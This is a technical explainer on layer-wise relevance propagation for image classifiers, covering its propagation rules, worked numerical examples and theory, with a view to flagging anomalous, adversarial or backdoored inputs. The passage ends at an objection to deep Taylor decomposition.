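# Layer-wise relevance propagation and its use to flag anomalous classifier inputs

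## What is layer-wise relevance propagation, and what is an anomalous input?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining single outputs of a neural network. It takes the network's score for one input, such as a photograph, and passes it backward through the layers until every pixel has a share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method so that people could check why an image classifier had given its answer. Some researchers have since used it to flag problem inputs. If the shares for a new input form an unusual pattern, the network may be handling that input badly. The input may be unlike anything in the training data, someone may have tampered with it, or the network may have got it wrong.

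### From pixels to scores

Take a classifier for traffic signs and a photograph of a stop sign. The photograph enters the network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Every later layer consists of neurons, units that each combine numbers from the layer before into one new number. Neuron *j* multiplies each incoming value *x_i* by a weight *w_ij*, adds up the products, and adds a constant *b_j* called the bias:

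z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j

A fixed function then turns *z_j* into the neuron's activation, the value it passes on. In image networks, this function is very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a neuron receives the values 0.8 and 0.5 through weights of 2 and −1, with a bias of 0.1. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2, so the activation is also 1.2. If the second weight were −4, the sum would be −0.3 and the activation would be 0.

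Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, apply each set of weights at many places in the picture. The neurons that share a set of weights form a channel, which tends to respond to one kind of pattern, such as an edge or a patch of red, wherever it occurs.

The last layer has one neuron for each class, and its raw scores are called logits. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 6 for "stop", 3 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield" become 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. People usually call the largest probability the network's confidence.

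A training algorithm adjusts the weights step by step until most labelled example images get high probabilities for their correct labels. The trained network is hard to interpret. Samek, Arras and colleagues give the example of VGG-16 in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. This well-known image network has 138 million weights and needs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one small picture.

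### Dividing a score among the pixels

A bare yes or no, Bach and colleagues argued, is of limited value to an expert who wants to know where in the image the evidence lies. They proposed to write the classifier's score *f(x)* for an image *x* as a sum with one term for each pixel *d*:

f(x) ≈ Σ_d R_d

*R_d* is the relevance of pixel *d*. It is positive for evidence that supports the class and negative for evidence against it. If the logit for "stop" is 6, the red border might have a relevance of 4, the lettering 3, and a tree behind the sign −1. The relevances sum only approximately to the score because some parts of the score, such as the biases, don't belong to any particular pixel. A relevance map shows these values in colour over the image.

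There are infinitely many ways to divide the score into shares that add up correctly, so a correct sum is not enough. Bach and colleagues gave the counterexample of a formula that divides the score in proportion to the size of each feature's contribution but gives every share the sign of the total. The shares add up correctly, yet no pixel can ever count against the prediction. LRP therefore bases the division on the network's own computation. It works back one layer at a time, splitting each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it and keeping the total the same, a property called conservation.

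One early demonstration of LRP used artificial pictures of polygons and circles. The classifier was a Bag of Words model, an older type that LRP also covers, and its training labels recorded only whether an image tile contained a polygon. The demonstration combined LRP with a related approximation for the top layer. The resulting map was positive around polygons, weakly negative around circles and close to zero in empty areas, although the labels never gave a shape's position.

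The gradient, an older tool, is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. It measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, so it is useful for changing a prediction, while a decomposition explains how the score came about. Samek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear classifier, whose score is Σ_i w_i x_i + b. Feature *i* contributes *w_i x_i* to the score, but its gradient is *w_i* for every input. A black pixel (value 0) with a weight of 5 has a gradient of 5, because brightening it would raise the score, but it contributes nothing to the current score. Bach and colleagues add that the gradient at a point has no direct relation to the size of the score there, and need not point toward the nearest input that would flip the prediction.

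LRP belongs to a large family of attribution methods, which give each input feature a number for its part in a prediction. Its usual points of comparison are these:

- Gradient: the derivative of the class score with respect to the feature.
- Gradient times input: that derivative multiplied by the feature's value, which for a linear classifier is exactly *w_i x_i*.
- Integrated gradients: the feature's difference from a baseline, such as a black image, multiplied by the average gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input.
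- SHAP: an estimate of the average change in the output when one adds the feature to the others, taken over every order in which one could add them.
- Grad-CAM: a coarse map that weights each channel of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, sums the channels and keeps the positive part.

LRP needs no sampling and takes about as long as one backward pass through the network, but it requires access to the network's weights and a suitable formula for each type of layer.

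### Four ways for an input to go wrong

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or class than the training data. A photograph of a dog is out-of-distribution for the traffic-sign classifier, which has no correct label to give it. In medicine, Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *NERO*, describe rare gut diseases that were absent from a classifier's training images and that it may confidently label as something common. Researchers disagree about how broad the term is. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, count only new classes, so a car is out-of-distribution for an animal classifier but a blurry photograph of a dog is not. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use a broader definition that includes data from another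 time or environment. Under this definition, a network may well classify an out-of-distribution input correctly.

An adversarial input is an image that an attacker has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The change may be too small for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such a small change can have a large effect. Suppose a neuron has *n* inputs whose weights have average size *m*, and the attacker shifts every input by ε in whichever direction raises the weighted sum. The sum then grows by ε*mn*. If *n* is 150,000, *m* is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, it grows by 10.5, which would overwhelm the logits in the stop-sign example.

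An attacker can also poison the training data, inserting or altering examples before training so that the network learns something its owner never intended. In a backdoor attack, the altered examples carry a small pattern, called the trigger, and the trained network gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger appears. *BadNets* (2017) describes networks whose training data included pictures of stop signs with triggers, labelled as speed-limit signs. The networks kept normal accuracy on clean images, so they would have passed a routine test, but they classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. A defender therefore has two things to look for, the altered examples in the training set and the inputs that later activate the backdoor.

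Finally, there are ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong. The photograph shows a real stop sign of a familiar kind and nobody has altered it, but the top logit is still "yield". *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, a survey by Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), divides anomalies into unintentional ones, which are out-of-distribution, and intentional ones, which are adversarial. A misclassified ordinary input fits neither category and, strictly speaking, is not an anomaly, since it comes from the same distribution as the training data. But anyone relying on the classifier would want a warning about it just as much.

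### Why high confidence is no guarantee

Checking for low confidence, the obvious way to detect anomalous inputs, misses many of every kind. Softmax compares the listed classes only with one another and has no entry for "none of these". Because it exponentiates the logits, a lead of 3 already makes one class about 20 times as probable as the next. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on pure random noise.

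*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's confidence toward 100%. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Almost any input, when multiplied by a growing number, eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the logits change at constant rates, and the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have the same linear part in a region. It does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum, but the noise experiment shows that the problem also occurs with bounded inputs.

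Attackers can make a classifier at least as confident in a wrong answer. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Attackers can also poison the training data so that the network learns to make confident errors. *BadNets* describes a network trained this way that labelled a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. Confidence isn't reliably low on ordinary mistakes either. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an average confidence of 80% on the errors of a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, and 86% on the errors of their digit classifier.

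All these networks are old and most are small, so the figures show that confident failure happens but not how often it happens in current systems. Confidence is still somewhat useful, since Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that it tends to be lower on errors and on inputs unlike the training data than on correct answers. It takes little compute to obtain, so it is the baseline that any relevance-based detector has to beat.

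### Measuring a detector

A relevance-based detector, like most others, scores how unusual each input is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Papers on these detectors often report two measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect. FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95%) is the share of anomalous inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better.

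Suppose 20 normal inputs get the whole-number scores from 1 to 20, one each, and four anomalous inputs get 12.5, 18.5, 19.5 and 25. There are 80 ways to pair an anomalous input with a normal one. The anomalous inputs outrank 12, 18, 19 and 20 normal ones respectively, so the anomalous input scores higher in 69 of the 80 pairs and the AUROC is about 86%. To accept 95% of the normal inputs, the detector must accept scores up to 19. Two of the four anomalous inputs score below that, so the FPR95 is 50%. A detector with a fairly high AUROC can therefore still miss half the anomalous inputs at this threshold.

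Neither figure depends on how rare anomalies are, but the alarm is less useful when they are rare. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs raises about 50 false alarms for each anomalous input.

In practice, AUROC varies a great deal with the data. Chhetri and colleagues trained classifiers on healthy findings in two collections of gut images and treated the other findings, mostly disease, as out-of-distribution. With one standard network, plain softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 90% on the first collection and 67% on the second.

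FPR95 can also mislead because papers differ on which class counts as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats normal inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead sets the threshold where the detector catches 95% of anomalies, then measures the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags. In the example, that threshold would have to catch all four anomalous inputs and would also flag the eight normal inputs from 13 to 20, so the same detector would have an FPR95 of 40% instead of 50%. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if one also reverses the scores.

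The class a paper calls positive does not always show how it set the threshold for FPR95. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical benchmark, calls out-of-distribution inputs positive but sets its threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass. Chhetri and colleagues do not state which class they count as positive, so one cannot safely compare their FPR95 figures with those of another paper.

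## How is relevance passed backward through a network?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of propagation rules, formulas that divide a neuron's relevance among the neurons feeding it. The rules share one basic scheme and differ mainly in how they handle negative contributions and sums close to zero. Different rules can give quite different relevance values for the same prediction, and a detector that scores these values can only be as informative as they are.

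### The basic scheme

The backward pass starts at the output. The user picks a class, usually the one the network predicted, and sets the relevance of its output neuron to its logit and that of every other output neuron to zero. When the network is wrong, Samek and colleagues suggest starting from the correct class instead, to find the features that supported it.

In the forward pass, neuron *i* contributes *z_ij = x_i w_ij* to the sum *z_j* of neuron *j*. LRP sends relevance back along the same connection in the same proportion:

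R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

An input that supplied 30% of the sum gets 30% of the relevance. Neuron *i* usually feeds many neurons in the next layer, so it collects a share from each of them:

R_i = Σ_j R_i←j

Conservation holds if the shares that each neuron hands out add up to its own relevance. With the layers numbered from the pixels (1) to the output (L), the conservation equation is:

f(x) = Σ_i R_i^(L) = … = Σ_i R_i^(2) = Σ_i R_i^(1)

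Bach and colleagues define LRP by this constraint rather than by a single formula, so many rules qualify. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged, so the activation function needs no rule of its own. A neuron that the ReLU set to zero contributed nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance under the proportional formula.

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases is small enough to work through by hand:

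- inputs: x1 = 1, x2 = 2
- hidden neurons: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 3 and h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2) = 1
- output: f = h1 − h2 = 2

### The rules, worked on one network

The simplest rule, LRP-0, uses the proportional formula as it stands:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) · R_j

The output neuron has a relevance of 2. Its inputs contributed 3 and −1, so h1 gets 3/2 × 2 = 3 and h2 gets −1/2 × 2 = −1. Next, h1 divides its 3 between x1 and x2, which contributed 1 and 2 to it and therefore get 1 and 2. The contributions to h2 were 2 and −1, with a sum of 1, so its relevance of −1 becomes −2 for x1 and +1 for x2. The share for x2 is positive because x2 holds down a neuron that counts against the output. In total, x1 has a relevance of 1 − 2 = −1 and x2 has 2 + 1 = 3, which add up to the output of 2. (On ReLU networks, LRP-0 gives the same result as gradient times input.)

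LRP-0 runs into trouble when large contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron's inputs contribute 5 and −4.99, the sum is 0.01, and the inputs get 500 and −499 times the neuron's relevance. LRP-ε limits this by pushing the denominator away from zero:

R_i = Σ_j x_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

With ε = 0.1, the multipliers 500 and −499 shrink to about 45 and −45, but some relevance disappears. Without a bias, a neuron with a positive sum loses the fraction ε/(z_j + ε), so neurons with weak sums lose the largest share and the map becomes sparser. Setting ε = 1 in the small network makes the loss visible. The output neuron passes 3/3 × 2 = 2 to h1 and −1/3 × 2 ≈ −0.67 to h2. Then h1 passes 0.5 to x1 and 1 to x2, while h2 passes −0.67 to x1 and 0.33 to x2. In total, x1 receives about −0.17 and x2 about 1.33, which add up to 1.17 instead of 2.

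The αβ rule avoids cancellation by dividing positive and negative contributions separately. Writing z⁺ for the positive part of a contribution and z⁻ for the negative part, and summing over all inputs *k* of neuron *j*:

R_i = Σ_j (α · z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻) · R_j, with α − β = 1

A larger α gives more weight to both kinds of evidence. With α = 2 and β = 1, the output neuron passes 4 to h1 and −2 to h2. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so the same setting appears there as β = −1. Readers need to check which version a paper uses. The rule conserves relevance only at neurons that have contributions of both signs. Both inputs of h1 are positive, so the β term has no negative contributions to distribute relevance to, and with α = 2 the formula would double h1's relevance unless the software handles this case separately.

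The most common setting is α = 1 and β = 0, known as the z+ rule, which drops negative contributions. In the example, the whole output of 2 goes to h1, which divides it into 0.67 for x1 and 1.33 for x2. So x1 has a relevance of −1 under LRP-0 and +0.67 under z+. The signs differ because x1 feeds both hidden neurons, and its effect through h2, which lowers the output, outweighs its effect through h1, which raises it. The z+ rule leaves out the path through h2.

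LRP-γ, which later papers credit to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, provides a gradual transition between these results. It increases positive weights by a factor that the user chooses:

R_i = Σ_j x_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_k x_k (w_kj + γ w_kj⁺) · R_j

At γ = 0 this rule is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches the z+ rule. In the small network, γ = 1 gives x1 a relevance of 0.27 and x2 a relevance of 1.73. The relevance of x1 is negative for γ below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and positive above it.

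Both LRP-γ and the αβ rule assume that a layer's inputs are zero or positive. That holds after a ReLU but often fails for pixels, because many image pipelines subtract an average value first. Another problem is that a pixel with the value 0 can never get any relevance from a formula that multiplies by *x_i*, even if the network relies on that spot being dark. The bounded rule for pixels, usually written z^B, therefore measures each pixel from the ends of its permitted range, with *l_i* the lowest and *u_i* the highest possible value:

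R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − u_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_k (x_k w_kj − l_k w_kj⁺ − u_k w_kj⁻) · R_j

No term in this formula can be negative. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the weight is −2, the term is (0 − 1) × (−2) = 2 for a black pixel and 0 for a white pixel. The black pixel receives the relevance because its darkness allowed the neuron to become active. A cruder option for the first layer is the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs and produces a smoother, coarser map.

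| Rule | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| z+ | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LRP-0 at the output, z+ below | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Relevance adds up to the output in four of the five rows, but x1's share in those rows can be positive, negative or zero. Conservation also doesn't guarantee that an input with no effect on the output gets zero relevance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that some LRP rules can give such an input relevance. In ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1), for example, the first and last terms always cancel, and LRP-0 correctly gives x1 zero. But the z+ rule drops the negative term, so at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 it gives x1 a third of the output.

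*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) derives LRP-0, z+ and the αβ rule from a single optimisation problem. The problem starts with a reference, which specifies the proportions in which each neuron's inputs contributed to it. Of all the ways to pass relevance back that satisfy conservation, the solution is the one closest to the reference in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. Taking the signed contributions as the reference gives LRP-0, and taking only the positive ones gives z+. The user still has to choose the reference.

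### Why practitioners mix rules

Early work applied one rule to the whole network. Using LRP-0 throughout a deep network produces noisy maps, because LRP-0 follows the gradient closely and the gradient of a deep ReLU network can change abruptly between almost identical inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering. Gibaru and Nyiri measured this sensitivity on VGG-16. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the maps from the other rules by 0.06% to 0.11%.

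Applying the z+ rule everywhere gives cleaner maps that hardly depend on the class. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) show this in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* with a picture of a cat and a dog. The relevance landed in much the same places whether they started from "tiger cat" or "Bernese mountain dog", because the rule follows strongly active neurons down through the network in both cases. They also warn that the αβ rule can reverse signs when the logit is negative. For example, if two inputs contribute 1 and −3, the logit is −2, and the z+ rule gives the whole −2 to the first input, even though it was the only one that supported the class.

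The usual remedy is a composite, which assigns different rules to different parts of the network:

- LRP-ε or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output, where every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Negative evidence survives here, and it helps to separate one class from another.
- The αβ rule or LRP-γ in the convolutional layers. Samek and colleagues argue that after so many nonlinear steps it is hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt, so it is more practical to favour positive contributions and give relevance to groups of pixels.
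- The bounded rule or the flat rule at the pixels.

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2020) applies a short version of this recipe to networks that detect tumours in tissue images. It uses LRP-ε with ε = 1 for the final fully connected layer and the z+ rule for the convolutional layers.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites on about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection in which one picture can show several kinds of object. They measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside hand-drawn boxes around the object. The share was 50–54% for the four composites they tried, 48% for LRP-0 in every layer and 40% for z+ in every layer. Spreading relevance evenly over the picture would have given 32%. A higher share is better only if the network relies on the object.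 To check this, they covered either the object or the background with a plain colour, and covering the object lowered the class score more.

No single composite is best. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, divided the layers of a VGG-13 network into four groups and tried every combination of six γ values from 0 to 10 on two versions of the network, for a total of 2,592 configurations. A high γ in the lowest layers, which removes much of the noise, helped on several measures. Otherwise the best setting depended on what they measured. A map's stability under small input changes depended mainly on γ in the lowest layers, while γ in the fully connected layers mostly determined how much the map varied with the class. Relevance values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same rules with the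 same settings.

Newer architectures can also violate a rule's assumptions. Gibaru and Nyiri tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative as well as positive, and found that the z+ rule lost part of the output. A version of the αβ rule whose weights can differ from neuron to neuron conserved the full output. Transformers, the networks behind language models, need further rules for their attention layers.

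### Biases, pooling and batch normalisation

Biases keep a share of the relevance. The neuron from the introduction has inputs of 0.8 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, a bias of 0.1 and a sum of 1.2. If its relevance is also 1.2, LRP-0 gives 1.6 to the first input and −0.5 to the second, and the remaining 0.1 stays with the bias. In general, the bias keeps the fraction *b_j/z_j* of the neuron's relevance. When this fraction is negative, the inputs get more than the neuron had. After counting the biases' shares on VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the rules conserved the output up to rounding error, but that the size of those shares differed between rules.

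Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, avoid the loss by spreading the bias and the stabiliser ε evenly over a neuron's inputs. This conserves relevance exactly, but an input that contributed nothing still gets a share. In the small network with ε = 1, this variant gives x1 a relevance of 0.46, while ordinary LRP-ε gives it −0.17. Arras and colleagues used ε = 0.01, which makes this side effect of ε much smaller.

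Pooling layers, which shrink the grid of activations, are simpler. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so all the relevance goes back to the neuron with that activation. An average-pooling layer is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the ordinary rules apply.

Batch normalisation needs more care. This common type of layer shifts and rescales each channel to keep training stable. It subtracts a mean *μ*, divides by the square root of a variance *v* plus a small constant *c*, multiplies by a learned scale *s* and adds a learned shift *t*. After training, all these numbers are fixed. If the layer directly follows a linear or convolutional layer with weight *w* and bias *b*, one can fuse the two into a single layer that computes exactly the same function:

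w′ = s · w / √(v + c)

b′ = s · (b − μ) / √(v + c) + t

*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes fusing each normalisation layer with the nearest convolutional or fully connected layer before running LRP, and Samek and colleagues describe this as the typical treatment. Fusing can change the relevance map completely. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron, and normalisation then multiplies the sum by −1 and adds 5. If relevance passes through the normalisation unchanged, the z+ rule then gives all of it to the first input. In the fused layer the contributions are −3 and 1, so the same rule gives the first input none. LRP can therefore produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function but are written with different layers.

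Fusing is a sensible default, but it doesn't always improve the map. Pahde and colleagues tested it on four image networks. One test measured faithfulness, which is how well a map matches what the output depends on. They blurred image regions in order of relevance and averaged the drop in the class score, so a larger drop means a more faithful map. With a composite of LRP-ε and z+, fusing raised the average drop from 0.26 to 0.33 on DenseNet-121 and left it at 0.30 on ResNet-18. With a composite based on α = 2, fusing lowered the drop from 0.29 to 0.20 on EfficientNet-B0.

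### What the backward pass costs

LRP doesn't have to store a separate message for every connection. One can rearrange the LRP-0 formula so that *x_i* stands outside the sum:

R_i = x_i · Σ_j w_ij · (R_j / z_j)

To apply the rule to a whole layer, LRP divides each relevance by the matching sum, multiplies the results by the layer's weights, and then multiplies by the activations. Multiplying by the weights is the same matrix multiplication that computes gradients during training. The other rules change the weights or the denominators and need only a few more operations per layer, so LRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Samek and colleagues report that a graphics processor can produce hundreds of explanations per second. Explaining a second class takes another backward pass.

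### Relevance inside the network

The backward pass gives a relevance to every neuron in every hidden layer before it reaches the pixels. In the small network, LRP-0 gave 3 to h1 and −1 to h2. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) points out that the backward pass produces these intermediate values without extra computation. They help to show which features the network used. A relevance map may highlight a bird's head, but it doesn't show whether the network used the colour, the eye or the texture of the feathers.

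The relevance of a convolutional channel forms a grid, or feature map, with one value for each position. Adding up the grid gives one number for the channel:

R_c = Σ_p,q R_(p,q,c)

Here *p* and *q* are the row and the column, and *c* is the channel. The sums for all the channels of a layer form a concept relevance vector. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, so summing reduces 100,352 relevance values to 512. These 512 numbers add up to the logit, apart from what biases and stabilisers absorb in the layers above. The vector no longer records where a feature was, which makes it easier to compare images that show the same object in different places. However, positive and negative relevance within a channel can cancel, so a channel that mattered in two places may have a value near zero.

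The same summary works for other kinds of data. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a convolutional network for DNA sequences, treating each filter as one concept and summing its relevance over sequence positions.

To find out where the network used a particular feature, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, restrict the backward pass to selected channels. The pass runs normally from the output down to the chosen layer. There it sets the relevance of every other channel to zero and continues to the pixels with what is left:

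R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · δ_j · R_j

The switch *δ_j* is 1 for neurons in the selected channels and 0 for the layer's other neurons. In layers without a selection, it is 1 for every neuron. In the small network, keeping only h1 gives x1 and x2 relevances of 1 and 2, and keeping only h2 gives −2 and 1. The two partial maps add up to the full LRP-0 result of −1 and 3. They also show that x1 supported the output through h1 and opposed it more strongly through h2, which the full result does not show.

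Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate the method on a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker. The ordinary relevance map mostly highlighted the head. The restricted maps traced two channels to the head, one for red spots and one for black eyes, and two channels for dots to the body. Dotted texture was the most relevant feature for this prediction. The researchers named the features by interpreting sample images that each channel responds to. The method also treats each channel as exactly one concept, which the researchers describe as a simplification.

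They choose those sample images by relevance instead of activation, because a strongly active channel may matter little for the class in question. A channel's activation is the same whichever class one wants to explain, while its relevance also depends on how the layers above use it. In the small network, h2's activation of 1 doesn't show that the neuron counted against the output.

One can also pick a part of the image and find which channels carried its relevance. Gibaru and Nyiri did this for VGG-16 with 200 photographs of cats and dogs. The animals' heads received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as their bodies, and largely different channels carried the relevance of the two regions.

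## What does a relevance score mean?

In the worked network, x1 had a relevance of −1 under LRP-0 and +0.67 under the z+ rule. Both numbers follow correctly from their rules, so we need to know what each one measures to decide whether x1 helped or hurt. For LRP-0 on ReLU networks, we know this exactly. The usual justification for most other rules is deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that leaves more to the user's choice than is apparent from its mathematics.

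### LRP-0 is gradient times input

On a ReLU network without biases, the LRP-0 relevance of an input equals its value times the derivative of the output with respect to it. To see why, divide each neuron's relevance by its activation and call the result *c*. The output neuron's relevance is the output itself, so its *c* is 1. An active ReLU passes on its sum unchanged, so *R_j / z_j* is simply *c_j*, and the LRP-0 formula becomes:

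R_i = x_i · Σ_j w_ij c_j, and therefore c_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j

The sum runs over the active neurons. The sum is the chain rule for derivatives, and the derivative of the output with respect to itself is also 1, so *c* is the derivative of the output at every layer.

In the example network, both hidden neurons are active, so near the input the output is (x1 + x2) − (2·x1 − 0.5·x2) = −x1 + 1.5·x2. The derivatives are −1 and 1.5. Multiplying them by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives −1 and 3, the same values that the backward pass produced.

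*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves the equivalence for all piecewise linear activation functions. The proof also covers networks with biases if each neuron's sum includes its bias. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) states the same result for LRP-ε on ReLU networks as ε approaches zero. With ε = 1, x1 had a relevance of −0.17.

An LRP-0 relevance is therefore the amount by which the score would fall if the feature went to zero while every active neuron stayed active and every inactive one stayed inactive. Setting x2 to 0 lowers the output from 2 to −1, which matches its relevance of 3. The relevance of x1 is −1, so setting x1 to 0 would raise the output to 3 if no neuron switched on or off. But h2 switches off when x1 falls to 0.5, so the output rises only to 2.5 and then falls back to 2 as x1 reaches 0.

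LRP-0 can even assign no relevance to inputs that together determine the output. In the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) with both inputs at 1, the ReLU is off, the output is 1 and both derivatives are zero, so LRP-0 assigns the whole score to the bias. Yet setting both inputs to 0 would lower the output to 0. Relevance can also jump when the output barely changes. For ReLU(x − 10), the relevance of x is 0 at x = 9.9 and 10.1 at x = 10.1, while the output rises only from 0 to 0.1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls these problems saturation and thresholding, and notes that gradient times input solves neither. Integrated gradients handles both but requires more computation. In the saturated example, with a baseline of zero, it gives each input a relevance of 0.5.

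### Deep Taylor decomposition

The other rules began as heuristics. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, set out to derive them from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and slopes there:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p) + higher-order terms

If the function is zero at *x̃*, called a root point, the first term vanishes. The terms in the sum then divide the score among the pixels, except for any part in the higher-order terms. For a network that detects buildings, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred out. Each pixel's share then measures how much its difference from the blurred photograph contributed to the score.

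Finding such a picture for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, and the gradients of deep networks are noisy. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time:

1. Treat the relevance of neuron *j* as a function of the activations in the layer below.
2. Approximate that function by the neuron's own activation times a constant, *c_j* · max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j). At the output neuron this is exact, with a constant of 1.
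3. Choose a root point, where the neuron's sum just reaches zero.
4. Expand around it. The function is linear wherever the neuron is active, so there are no higher-order terms, and the share of input *i* is (x_i − x̃_i) · w_ij · c_j. Add up each input's shares and repeat one layer down.

Different root points give different rules. Take h2 = ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2) on its own, at x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and suppose that it has a relevance of 1:

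| Rule | Root point (x1, x2) | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (0.33, 1.33) | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| z+ | (0.50, 2.00) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| w² | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The w² rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. It uses the nearest root point and suits inputs that can take any value. The z+ rule reaches its root point by lowering only the inputs with positive weights, so the root point has no negative activations. The bounded rule for pixels keeps its root point within the permitted range of brightness. The theory also covers LRP-ε, although its reference point is not quite a root. For ε = 1, that point is (0.5, 1), where h2 still equals 0.5, which is exactly the relevance that the rule loses. Samek and colleagues list the flat rule and the αβ rule with β above zero as the rules that the theory does not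 cover.

This view also explains why LRP-0 is noisy in deep networks. Its root point, the origin, is usually far from the input, so the comparison includes differences that have little to do with the object.

Montavon and colleagues proved that the w², z+ and bounded rules conserve relevance and never make it negative. The proof covers a network with one layer of ReLUs whose outputs are added up and whose biases are zero or negative. They trained such a network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit. The w² and bounded rules conserved its output, while a single expansion of the whole network around a nearby root lost a large part of it. They required relevance to be non-negative because they assumed that the model contains no evidence against the class, so an all-positive z+ map doesn't show that the network found no such evidence.

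### The objection about root points

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) object that the theory allows almost any choice of root points, and therefore almost any explanation.

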